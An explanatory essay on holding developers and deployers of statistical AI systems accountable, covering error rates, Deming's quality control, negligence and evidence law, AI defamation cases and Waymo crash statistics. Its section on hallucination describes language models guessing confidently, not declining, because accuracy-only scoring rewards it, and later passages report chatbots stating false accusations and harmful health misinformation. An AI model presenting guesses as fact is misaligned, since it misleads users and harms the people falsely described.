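# Accountability for Statistical AI Systems: Judging Many Decisions or Single Acts

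## Why one error says little about a system that decides by statistics

Accountability means having to explain one's actions to someone else, be judged for them and possibly face a penalty. A machine-learning system is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in data instead of rules a programmer wrote. The developer, who builds the system, and the deployer, who uses it on other people, may both have to answer for it. Such systems read scans in hospitals, screen loan applicants for banks and drive some cars. Each system makes the same kind of decision thousands or millions of times, and some of those decisions are wrong.

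Aggregate accountability means holding someone answerable for a system's record over many decisions, while single-act accountability means holding them answerable for one decision and the harm it did, regardless of the rest of the record. Courts hearing injury claims have mostly used single-act accountability, while regulators of medical devices and airlines rely heavily on records. Which approach suits a statistical system depends partly on how its errors arise.

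### From an input to an error rate

A trained model is a very large arithmetic formula. A system that looks for skin cancer in photographs, for example, receives each photograph as a list of numbers, one or more per pixel. The software combines these with millions of other numbers, the model's weights, to produce a score between 0 and 1. The deployer picks a threshold, such as 0.5, and the software flags every photograph that scores above it. A program sets the weights automatically during training. It goes through thousands of photographs that doctors have already labelled and repeatedly adjusts the weights to move the scores closer to the labels. A language model works similarly, but its output is a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws from those probabilities to write a reply.

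Training improves a model's fit across all its examples but doesn't guarantee the right answer in any particular case. Developers therefore describe a model by its error rate, the number of wrong or harmful decisions divided by the exposure, which might be measured in decisions, patients or miles driven. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) imagine a skin-cancer system that reaches 94% accuracy in testing. It gets about 6 patients in every 100 wrong, and its developer can describe each of those errors as expected. They add that a score of 100% would not reassure anyone in the field, because it usually means that the model has fitted its training examples too closely and will do badly on new ones.

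### Why some error stays

Part of the remaining error comes from cases that look alike but have different correct answers. Suppose 100 patients have moles so similar that the model gives every one a score of 0.3, and 30 of the moles are malignant. If the clinic treats all 100 as harmless, it misses 30 cancers. If it treats all 100 as cancer, it alarms 70 healthy people. No threshold gets fewer than 30 wrong. A biopsy would separate the two groups, but then the clinic would be using a different system with different inputs. Doctors also mislabel some of the training photographs, and the model learns some of those mistakes. Mislabeled test photographs make the measured error rate less accurate too.

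OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes the extreme case. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs using millions of pet photos labelled "cat" or "dog". If the same photos are instead labelled with each pet's birthday, no algorithm, however advanced, can predict the labels reliably, because birthdays are essentially random.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind that explanation, turned the thought into a theorem about "hallucinations", the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. They show that some would occur even if the training text contained no errors at all. The proof compares writing with a quiz. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones (V) and false ones (E). Build a quiz in which half the items are valid training texts and half are random false ones, and the task is to sort them.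 Any language model can serve as a quiz-taker: count a text as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false texts. Then:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. The term δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it counts as valid and the share of training text they make up. Pretraining, the first stage of training, tends to keep δ small, since a difference would mean that rescaling the probabilities could still improve the fit. The remaining term is the model's error rate on the quiz. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can sort correct spellings from incorrect ones, but it can only guess at a birthday that never appeared in the training text. To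 estimate how common such missing facts are, the proof uses Alan Turing's result that the share of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This result applies to models fresh from pretraining, before developers start correcting them. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the argument defined a "fact" as whatever the source documents contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even if the statement were true. The 2025 theorem avoids this problem by taking the division into valid and false texts as given.

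A model can also decline to answer, which matters more for accountability. Kalai and colleagues observe that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. OpenAI compares two of its own models on a test of factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model would rank higher on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that such scoring pushes developers towards models that guess, and they propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses 3 points and a right one gains 1, guessing raises the expected score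 only when the model is more than 75% confident. A language model's error rate therefore partly reflects what it could never learn from its data and partly its developer's choices about when it should decline to answer.

### One harmed person, two models

Suppose two models each make 1,000,000 decisions, and every wrong decision harms one person. Model A has an error rate of 0.1% and harms about 1,000 people. Model B has an error rate of 0.2% and harms about 2,000. Other things being equal, a hospital should choose A.

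A harmed person may come forward with a complete file of the input, the score and the injury, but the file could be identical whether model A or model B made the decision. The chance that A gets through a million decisions without harming anyone is 0.999 multiplied by itself a million times, a decimal with more than 400 zeros before its first nonzero digit. Both models were practically certain to harm somebody, so finding one such person is no evidence about which model was used.

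An inspector who picked one decision at random and found it wrong would learn slightly more. This is twice as likely to happen with B, so the odds that the system is B would go from even to two to one. But claimants come from the wrong decisions, and their files leave out the 998,000 or 999,000 that went well. Telling A from B requires counting both right and wrong decisions, in enough cases that chance is unlikely to hide the difference.

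Real models can differ by far more than a factor of two. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which researchers gave 57 language models 200 invented species names each and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". The models made up classifications for anywhere from 0.5% of the names (gpt-5-nano) to 92% (llama-3.2-3b-instruct). The 0.5% is one name out of 200, and a biologist who saw only that answer could not have known that it came from the model with the lowest rate in the test.

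### Errors that belong to the process

Manufacturers faced this problem long before neural networks existed. Shewhart (1939), in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, recounts how makers of interchangeable parts began in about 1787 by aiming for exact dimensions. They found that they could not make parts exactly alike, did not need to, and could not afford to keep trying. By about 1870 they were working to upper and lower tolerance limits instead, and some parts still fell outside them. Shewhart, an engineer and statistician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, held that further control stops being economical when its cost begins to exceed the savings from fewer rejected parts. This rule is reasonable for telephone parts but fits less well where a defect injures a stranger, because much of the cost then does not appear in the factory's accounts.

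Shewhart also worked out how to sort the causes of variation into two kinds. His follower W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who taught the method to Japanese industry, called them common and special. In *Statisticians Report to Management* (1972), Deming defines common causes as faults of the system, which affect all workers in a section equally and remain until management removes them. Special causes are local, such as a fault in one machine. To separate the two, a worker plots results on a control chart, with limits calculated from the process's own output. A point outside the limits signals a special cause, which the worker can usually find and fix. Variation inside the limits needs no adjustment by the worker. The limits balance the risk of adjusting a process that should be left alone against the risk of failing to adjust one that needs it. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic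 Production* (1975), Deming roughly estimated from his own experience that the system accounts for 85% of trouble.

Deming taught the point with a game. As Quality Digest describes it, volunteers dip a paddle with 50 holes into a box of 8,000 beads, 20% of them red. Each red bead counts as a defect, and Deming often warns the volunteers against producing them. An average dip brings up 10 red beads, and chance alone puts nearly every dip between 2 and 18. A volunteer who draws 6 looks more careful than one who draws 15, though both did the same thing. Hunter, in *Lessons From the Red Bead Experiment with Dr. Deming*, grants that the game is a simplification but says that businesses reward and punish people on very similar data every day.

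Blaming people for common causes does damage and leaves those causes in place. Deming thought it demoralising and costly to confront a worker with a defective item when the worker's process was stable, since only a change in the system could reduce the defects. He once asked the manager of a trucking company how much of its shortage and damage (7,911 cases at one terminal in 1974) was the drivers' fault. The manager replied, "All of it," and Deming took this as a guarantee that the losses would continue.

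A model with a steady error rate of 0.1% is a process of this kind. The nurse who follows its score is in much the same position as the volunteer with the paddle, and disciplining her does not lower the error rate for the next million patients. A clinic that lowers its threshold after every missed cancer is adjusting a stable process, and it gets more false alarms as a result. However, a stable process can still have faults. *Funnel plots, performance variation and the Myocardial Infarction National Audit Project 2003–2004*, which compares hospital units in the UK, cautions that a unit inside the limits may still have moderate systematic problems.

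Management is still responsible for built-in error. Deming accepted that a defective item will occasionally slip out despite scrupulous care, and he refused to call that carelessness, provided the manufacturer holds the process steady at the right level and has records to show it. Those records must include what the manufacturer did about common causes. Unlike workers, management may not leave the remaining variation to chance.

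Cooper and colleagues worry that developers will use the excuse without meeting its condition. They build on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 argument that programmers escaped blame by treating bugs as inevitable, and they think statistical error makes the excuse more plausible than it was then. They also note that as tools improve, errors that were once unavoidable can become the result of sloppy work. That seems right, and it means that the fact that some error is unavoidable never settles whether a particular system's amount of error was unavoidable.

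### One set of weights, every decision

The factory comparison fails in one respect. Ten doctors have different habits, so one doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients, and retraining that doctor doesn't change the other nine. A model makes every decision with the same weights, so a flaw repeats wherever a similar input turns up. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten independent trials it answered 2 or 3, never the correct 1. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spells the word out letter by letter before answering and counts reliably. A developer that finds such a remedy can send it to every copy under its control at once, which no medical school can do with its graduates, but a botched remedy spreads just as fast.

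When a system makes many decisions, the harm from its errors can also be concentrated in one group of people or, for an insurer, arrive all at once. Model A's overall error rate of 0.1% could combine a rate of 0.05% among 900,000 people with a rate of 0.55% among another 100,000. The errors would then harm 450 people in the larger group and 550 in the smaller one, for the same total of 1,000.

A single error is still useful because an investigator can run the same input again, change one detail at a time and see whether the error returns, which is impossible with a tired doctor. One error is little evidence of the overall error rate, but it can lead the investigator to a flaw that causes hundreds of others. Such a flaw does not fit neatly into Deming's scheme, because it is built into the system like a common cause, but someone can track it down and fix it like a special cause.

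Some errors can't be judged by the system's error rate alone. Training involves random choices, so a second run on the same data can produce a model that has nearly the same error rate but treats some individuals differently. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) connects this with due process and the legal idea of an arbitrary decision. For a person near the threshold, the outcome may have depended on the random choices made in training.

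### Four jobs of accountability

Theorists have mostly asked what accountability is. Cooper and colleagues bring together two answers. In the first, from moral philosophy, people answer for harm they caused through faulty action. In the second, from the political scientist Mark Bovens, accountability is a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify itself to a forum, which can question it, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. It also helps to ask what accountability is for. It can serve to set a standard of conduct, correct the system, punish, or compensate. Whether to judge the system's record or a single act can depend on which purpose is at stake.

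A standard sets how much care or safety people owe. If B's developer could have matched A at modest cost, B's error rate of 0.2% may be too high, and only the record of many decisions can show that. Other standards apply to single acts. A court applying negligence law, for example, considers whether someone took reasonable care on a particular occasion. Correcting the system requires both kinds of evidence, because a single case may show where the flaw is, while the record shows how much harm it does and whether the repair worked.

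Punishment depends on wrongdoing, and error counts are a poor guide to wrongdoing. The developer of A may have done nothing wrong in any of its 1,000 cases, while a developer who hid a known flaw may deserve a penalty even if its system's record is better than every rival's.

The record matters least to a person who is asking for compensation. Someone injured by A has lost as much as someone with the same injury from B, even though A has the better average. It can still be unclear who is owed an answer. Cooper and colleagues describe a group that faces a raised error rate, where only one member is harmed. They find it hard to say whether the developer must answer to everyone it exposed to the risk or only to the person who was hurt.

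## How negligence law judges a single act

A person who wants compensation for a careless injury usually sues in negligence, the main fault-based claim in tort law (the law of civil wrongs). The claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care, as a doctor does to a patient, and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. The breach must have caused the injury, which usually means that the injury would not have happened without it. The claimant must also have suffered damage of a kind for which courts award compensation. The claim fails if any element is missing, so a surgeon is not liable in negligence for operating drunk if nobody is harmed, or for a patient's death if the surgeon took reasonable care.

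In negligence law, breach depends on how a person acted on one occasion. A driver who runs a red light while reading a text message has breached her duty, even if she had driven for thirty years without a crash.

### The price of a precaution

The best-known account of breach comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while the man who should have been on board was away. Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent when

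B < P × L

Here B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the accident, and L is the size of the loss. Strictly, P should be how much the precaution lowers that probability.

Suppose a clinic uses a model to screen photographs of moles, and a doctor can re-read any photograph for $10. When the model's score is just under the threshold, re-reading catches a cancer the model missed once in 500 cases, and a missed cancer costs the patient $200,000. P × L is then 0.002 × $200,000, or $400, so a clinic that skips the $10 check is negligent. When the score is close to zero, re-reading catches a cancer only once in 100,000 cases. P × L is then $2, so the clinic may skip the check. A low-scoring patient whose cancer goes unnoticed therefore has no claim, even though a $10 re-reading would have caught it.

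Courts seldom have such precise figures, but the example shows that even a judgment about one act depends on a rate. P is a frequency across many similar photographs, so nobody can determine it from just one. The court is still judging a single act, because it considers whether this clinic should have re-read this photograph, given what the clinic knew that day.

### Nobody chose the output

A trained model complicates the breach step most. When a driver runs a red light, the claimant can point to something the driver did. But when a model gives a photograph of a malignant mole a score of 0.1, no person chose that score, and the developer could not have predicted it. The developer did choose the training data, the clinic chose the threshold, and a nurse chose to follow the score, so the claimant has to show that one of these choices was careless.

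The result of Hand's formula depends on which choice the court examines. Take the two models from the previous section, with error rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, and suppose the developer of the worse one could have matched the better one by spending $2 million. Each wrong decision costs its victim $10,000. For any one person, the improvement cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $10 and doesn't justify spending $2 million. But the same $2 million protects all 1,000,000 people, preventing 1,000 injuries worth $10 million, so on this calculation the developer was negligent. It seems right to count everyone, because the developer released one model to all of them. The finding of breach then applies equally to all 2,000 victims and does not depend on the facts of the particular claimant's case.

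Causation is also harder to prove, because the claimant must show that a more careful developer's model would have got this particular photograph right, which a lower overall error rate doesn't guarantee.

### The doctor who follows the score, or ignores it

Many models only make recommendations to a person, who is an obvious defendant. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) argues that negligence law will often fail patients and clients in this situation. A doctor must understand her tools well enough to use them with care. But people buy these tools to find patterns that humans can't see, so she may be unable to tell a surprising output that is right from one that is wrong. Selbst adds that people have limited attention when they work with machines, that software brings security flaws into decisions once made without it, and that errors may fall more heavily on some groups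 than on others. No theory of negligence holds people liable for harm they could not have prevented by taking more care.

This problem can arise even when the tool reduces errors. Suppose that doctors working alone miss 100 cancers a year, 40 of them through carelessness. With a model they miss 50, only 5 of them through a doctor's carelessness. The number of patients who can win a negligence claim against their doctor then falls from 40 to 5.

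Selbst is reluctant to shift all the blame to the manufacturer, because professionals could then escape their duty of care by buying a more advanced computer. Courts normally learn over time how to judge whether a new technology was used carefully. Selbst doubts that they will do so with AI, given corporate secrecy, the speed of development and the differences between settings, and wants legislation that at least requires systems to be interpretable and transparent. The argument is strongest for tools whose output the user cannot check. It is much weaker for a lawyer who files a precedent that a chatbot made up, since the lawyer could have checked whether it existed.

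A patient may also complain that the doctor did not use a model, or overruled one that was right. *From Optional to Obligatory*, an Oxford Law Blogs post by Amelie Sophie Berz, a doctoral candidate in law at Oxford, argues that under English law a model's better average accuracy does not by itself create a duty to use or follow it. English courts weigh the size of the risk, the gravity of the harm, the cost of precautions and the usefulness of what the defendant was doing. A clinician may know how a model performed in testing without knowing whether the test patients resembled her own. She also has to compare the model's accuracy with hers. If a model is right 94% of the time and the average doctor 90%, a specialist who is right 97% of the time would do worse by always deferring to it.

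For Berz, therefore, a clinician's duty to use a device depends on what its makers disclose about its data, design and limitations, and a duty to follow a particular output depends on whether the clinician can find out how the device reached it. She also sees a role for official guidance. A public body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence can study a device's record and recommend it, so that each doctor does not have to assess the record alone. Under the English case *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent in following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper.

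Berz is right that an average isn't enough, but much of her argument rests on ignorance that a hospital could reduce by logging every disagreement between doctor and device and later checking who was right. A specialist who had overruled the device 200 times and been wrong 150 times would find it hard to argue that overruling it again was reasonable.

### The machine in the employee's place

Under vicarious liability, employers often have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. The claimant must still show that an employee was negligent. When a company replaces a human driver with software, the software cannot count as a negligent employee, because a program is not a legal person and cannot owe anyone a duty.

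In December 2017, an automated car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began changing lanes in San Francisco at 12 miles per hour. When a minivan ahead slowed down, the car moved back towards its original lane and clipped Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had ridden into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson in their report for overtaking unsafely. He sued General Motors the next month, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, thinks this was probably the first such accusation in a US court filing. The parties settled, so no court ruled on it.

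Casey's title plays on *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", a rule that lets a court infer negligence from the accident. In the classic English case, from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's upper window onto a passer-by. The passer-by did not have to show who had let go of it. Courts usually require that such accidents rarely happen without negligence and that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. Casey argues that the same reasoning can settle many cases about automated machines. The claimant doesn't need to find a faulty line of code, because the machine's detailed log records the accident. A log might show that a car detected a motorcyclist two seconds before it moved into his path. Casey sees no need for a new liability regime and rejects a blanket exemption for vehicles that pass some safety threshold.

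The inference of negligence depends on how often such accidents happen without it. If carelessness explains 95 of every 100 falling barrels, a court can reasonably infer it when another barrel falls. But even a carefully built model makes some errors, so the inference should work well when a car drives into a parked lorry in daylight, which a competent system almost never does, and badly when a model misses a cancer that looks like a harmless mole. A car's log may prove that the car made a bad manoeuvre without proving that any engineer was careless, which matters unless the court judges the car as if it were a driver.

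### What statistics can prove about one occasion

In US federal courts, Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars a party from using a person's character to prove that the person acted in line with it on a particular occasion. In a car crash case, neither side can use the driver's record to show how carefully she drove that day, whether that record is twenty clean years or three earlier crashes. The worry is that jurors would reward good people and punish bad ones instead of working out what happened. A party can still use earlier acts for other purposes, such as showing that the driver knew her brakes were faulty. A separate rule allows evidence of habit, meaning a person's regular response to a specific situation.

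Rule 404 refers to a person's character, so it arguably doesn't cover a model, and a model's fixed weights produce something closer to a habit anyway. But even if a court admitted a developer's test results, they would often help the developer little. A record of 99.9% correct decisions is good evidence that an unchecked output is right. Once both sides agree that the output was wrong, the record is evidence only of how carefully the developer built the system.

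Courts also distrust bare statistics as proof of who did something. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a woman in Massachusetts said that a bus had forced her car into a parked one at night. She could not identify the bus, but only one company had a licence to run a bus line on that street. The state's highest court held that it was not enough for the mathematical chances to favour her claim. Scholars later turned the case into the blue-bus puzzle, in which a bus injures a pedestrian who can prove only that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town. Most lawyers think she should lose, even though a civil claimant normally has to show only that her account is more likely than not. They would probably let her win if an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time said that the bus was blue.

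One explanation is that the witness's answer depends on what happened, while the company's share of the buses would be 80% whichever bus had hit her. Another concerns incentives. If courts accepted market share as proof, the Blue Bus Company would pay for every such accident even though its buses caused about 80% of them, and its rivals would pay for none. Berz reports a further objection, that this reasoning ignores a defendant's ability to behave differently from its peers. With automated systems, the puzzle should seldom arise in its original form, because logs normally record which model made a decision. It returns when a claimant knows which model erred but has only statistics to show that carelessness caused the error.

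English courts have sometimes allowed statistics to settle causation by asking whether the defendant's conduct doubled the claimant's risk. Let R be the risk with the conduct divided by the risk without it. Of all the injuries among exposed people, the share due to the conduct is

(R − 1) / R

This share exceeds one half when R exceeds 2, which makes causation more likely than not. In *XYZ v Schering* (2002), a case about contraceptive pills and cardiovascular injuries, the judge put R at about 1.7, which gives a share of 41%, and the claims failed. Berz explains that the test requires complete and sound data, and that courts have looked favourably on further criteria, such as whether a causal link is biologically plausible.

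Under this test, a small difference in a model's error rate can determine whether all of its victims can prove causation or none can. Suppose a hospital carelessly buys a model with an error rate of 0.19% when it could have had one with 0.1% for the same price. R is 1.9, and none of the 1,900 victims in a million decisions can prove causation. If the rate is 0.21%, R is 2.1, and all 2,100 victims can prove causation, including those the better model would also have harmed.

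The formula also assumes that the better model would have made its 1,000 errors on the same people, but two models can fail on quite different patients. If their errors were unrelated, the better model would have been right about 99.9% of the people the worse one harmed, and nearly all of them should win on causation. A court can find out more directly by running the claimant's own photograph through the better model, a test that isn't possible with a pill. If the careful alternative is a model that no one ever trained, the court can't run this test and has to rely on statistics again.

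### Tracing an output to design choices

Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) that people can always trace an AI output back to deliberate human decisions, and that judging those decisions is enough. He sorts them into five layers. Someone chooses the objective function, the quantity that training tries to improve. The developer then chooses the training data and shapes the model's behaviour. A deployer chooses the audience, the instructions and the safeguards, and a user writes the prompt. Afterwards, the people running or using the system have a duty to notice harm and respond. At each layer, a court would ask whether the party made the choice, whether the choice caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much of the blame the party should bear. Hilbert has given expert testimony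 in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, so he isn't a neutral observer.

Hilbert explains his view with dice. A manufacturer who puts the same number on every side of a die has chosen the result, while one who makes a fair die has chosen only the odds. The second manufacturer is still responsible for selling a die with those odds, and more so if some foreseeable run of rolls would hurt someone. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides, whose odds the developer shaped through training.

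Hilbert also objects when companies play down a harm because its rate is low. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which comes to about 630,000 of roughly 900 million people. He adds that even a single case matters in law, citing treason, which has led to fewer than forty US prosecutions in over two centuries.

The 630,000 figure counts users who show signs of illness, some of whom would have shown those signs without ChatGPT. It is good evidence that OpenAI should expect to serve a great many vulnerable people and should design for them, but it can't show that a particular conversation harmed a particular person. It is also an aggregate, a rate multiplied by an exposure, so it fits awkwardly into an argument for judging single acts.

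Hilbert gives the example of a user who asks a health chatbot a neutral question and receives dangerous misinformation. He traces the answer to the decision to let the system answer such questions, its tendency to hallucinate and its use in a high-risk setting. He concedes that none of this leads to a specific parameter or configuration decision. Each of these choices affected every user of the chatbot. If the company was careless in making them, it was equally careless towards a person who asked the same question and happened to get a good answer. The injury determines who can sue and for how much, but the finding of fault is about how the company built and deployed the system, not the single answer.

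Hilbert comes close to accepting this when he writes that randomness moves blame from the specific output to the choice of distribution. Judging a distribution requires evidence about many outputs. He cites KORA, a child safety benchmark on which scores for handling emotional grooming and manipulation ranged from 0% for Grok 4 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. He takes the spread as a sign that low scores reflect business choices rather than technical limits, a reasonable argument that relies entirely on comparing the models' records.

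He also discusses a 2026 jury verdict with the same structure, in *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*. The judge allowed one young plaintiff to sue over product features, such as beauty filters and engagement maximisation, rather than over other people's posts. The jury found against Meta and Google and awarded her both compensatory and punitive damages. The case concerned only her injuries, though the features had reached millions of other users.

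His last layer is different because a court can judge a single failure on its own. If a company learns that a particular user is in danger and does nothing, a court can judge it much like a lifeguard who ignored a swimmer's shouts. A claim comes closer to ordinary negligence the more it depends on warnings about one person.

Hilbert proposes reversing the burden of proof for claimants who can't examine how a model works. Once a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, the company would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This would help claimants considerably. It would also lead companies to submit many test results and comparisons between systems, since they would have few other ways to meet the burden.

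### One false statement, and a company's efforts against all of them

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court considered this kind of general evidence in a claim about a single output. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued for defamation, which in Georgia requires at least negligence about whether the statement was true. On 19 May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) explains the court's three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he had no damages to recover.

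Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes hallucinate. In the order, quoted at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, the court rejected this as strict liability, meaning liability without fault, because a developer would have to pay for every mistaken output "no matter the care it took" to reduce errors. Walters had offered no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used. The court also found that OpenAI had exercised reasonable care, based on its "industry-leading efforts" to make hallucinations less likely and its repeated warnings to users. Bar and Bench reproduces this passage in *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.

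In deciding fault, the court therefore judged one false statement by the care OpenAI had taken to prevent false statements in general. OpenAI's expert had testified about that care, and Walters did not try to rebut him. A comparison of error rates would have been a tougher test, because a company can make great efforts and still have a worse error rate than its rivals. Goldman, a law professor, points out that a company of OpenAI's size in effect sets the industry standard that courts will use to judge it, while smaller developers may struggle to keep up. The warnings may not protect developers forever. Tedone expects that as people rely on these systems more, it will become harder to assume that users know better than to believe a chatbot.

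Another US case may test how far the Georgia reasoning extends. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), a Delaware judge refused in July 2026 to dismiss a claim by the activist Robby Starbuck, who says that Google's chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault. The judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. At this stage, a court generally assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so it would consider evidence of Google's care or Bard's accuracy only later.

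In 2026 Google responded to a single harm by citing its system's overall accuracy, but it did this in the press. Its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had wrongly linked two German publishers to scams after confusing them with other companies. In May a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making the claims. The judgment's summary of Google's submissions includes no accuracy figure. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could check the links. The court attributed the text to Google because only Google controlled the system, and held that a reader's ability to check a statement does not excuse whoever made it. Google afterwards told The Decoder, in *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), that the "overwhelming majority" of its overviews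 were accurate. The same article cites an analysis by the startup Oumi that put the figure at 91%.

Even a much better figure would probably not have helped. The publishers wanted an injunction, and under German law the person responsible for such an interference must end it whether or not they were at fault. Walters wanted money and had to prove fault, so the two rulings don't contradict each other. The Munich judges also noted that the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form, and that Google had still not compared the text with its sources. A court can judge that failure to respond to a specific warning without knowing anything about the other overviews.

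*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists three more German rulings from 2025 and 2026 that support the same conclusion. One of them may go to the Federal Court of Justice. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google will appeal in the Munich case. While the injunction stands, each violation can cost Google up to €250,000, however accurate its other overviews are.

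## What it takes to measure a record

When Google said that the "overwhelming majority" of its AI Overviews were accurate, it did not explain what it counts as an error, how many overviews it had checked, or whether it treats a wrong football score as seriously as a false accusation of fraud. Anyone judging a system by its record has to settle these points first, because the same system can look good or bad depending on how they are settled.

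Driverless taxis make a good test case, because US companies have to report their crashes and one of them, Waymo, also publishes its mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, supported the study. Waymo's cars, with nobody at the wheel, had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the human drivers' 4.06.

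### What counts as a harm

Companies report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Until June 2025, its reporting order covered almost any physical contact. Human drivers only have to tell the police about a crash if it injures someone or causes damage above a set amount, which was $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California and Texas. They often don't report even these crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

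To make the comparison fair, the three researchers read the written account of every incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They began with 977 incidents from all companies and removed those that happened off public roads, those with a human driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. They judged 159 of the remaining 736 to be reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved Waymo's driverless cars.

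Without the last filter, Waymo's driverless cars would have had 372 crashes in the same 50 million miles. That is 7.4 per million, or 83% more than human drivers. The filter therefore determines whether Waymo's cars appear safer than human drivers. It is right in principle, since the unfiltered comparison counts every scrape for Waymo but only police-reported crashes for human drivers. However, it depends on readers' judgments of accounts that the companies wrote and partly redacted. The study provides a check on those judgments, because 16% of the reports that the researchers rejected as too minor mentioned police involvement. If the same share applies to Waymo's driverless cars, counting all the rejected incidents with police involvement raises Waymo's rate to about 2.3 per million, still 44% below the human rate.

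The same problem produced contradictory headlines a decade ago. *Are Self-Driving Cars More or Less Crash-Prone?* (Crowe, 2015) reported a University of Michigan study which found that self-driving cars crashed at nearly five times the human rate. Two years later, Teoh and Kidd counted only crashes that met the threshold for a police report and found that Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, crashed 64% less often than human drivers.

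Another choice is whether to count crashes that someone else caused. The researchers thought the Waymo car was the main contributor, or might have been, in only 10 of the 64 crashes. Leaving out the other 54 would make the fleet look safer than it is, because a car that brakes oddly can be hit from behind without being formally at fault. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

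A crash rate leaves out harms that involve no crash, such as delays to emergency vehicles. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) describes a Waymo that held up an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer climbed in and moved the car.

### Whose miles

Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers depends on whether miles driven without a passenger are counted. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger, whereas a human-driven car always has somebody in it. In San Francisco, the IIHS study found 1.56 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.40 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate was 35% lower. If half of Waymo's miles there were empty, the same crashes amount to 3.12 per million miles with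 a passenger aboard, which is 30% higher than the human rate.

Whether to use vehicle miles or passenger miles depends on who is asking. An empty car can run over a pedestrian as easily as a full one, so vehicle miles are the right exposure for someone who lives on a street where the cars drive. A city that wants to know how many crashes occur for each journey the service provides should use passenger miles. Human taxis also drive around empty, so a comparison with them would probably favour Waymo more, but Waymo says nobody publishes the crash and mileage data needed to make it.

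Empty cars also lower the injury rate because they have no occupants to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 were empty, and 81% of the empty cars' crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% for the occupied cars. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that deploy an airbag are down by about as much as injuries.

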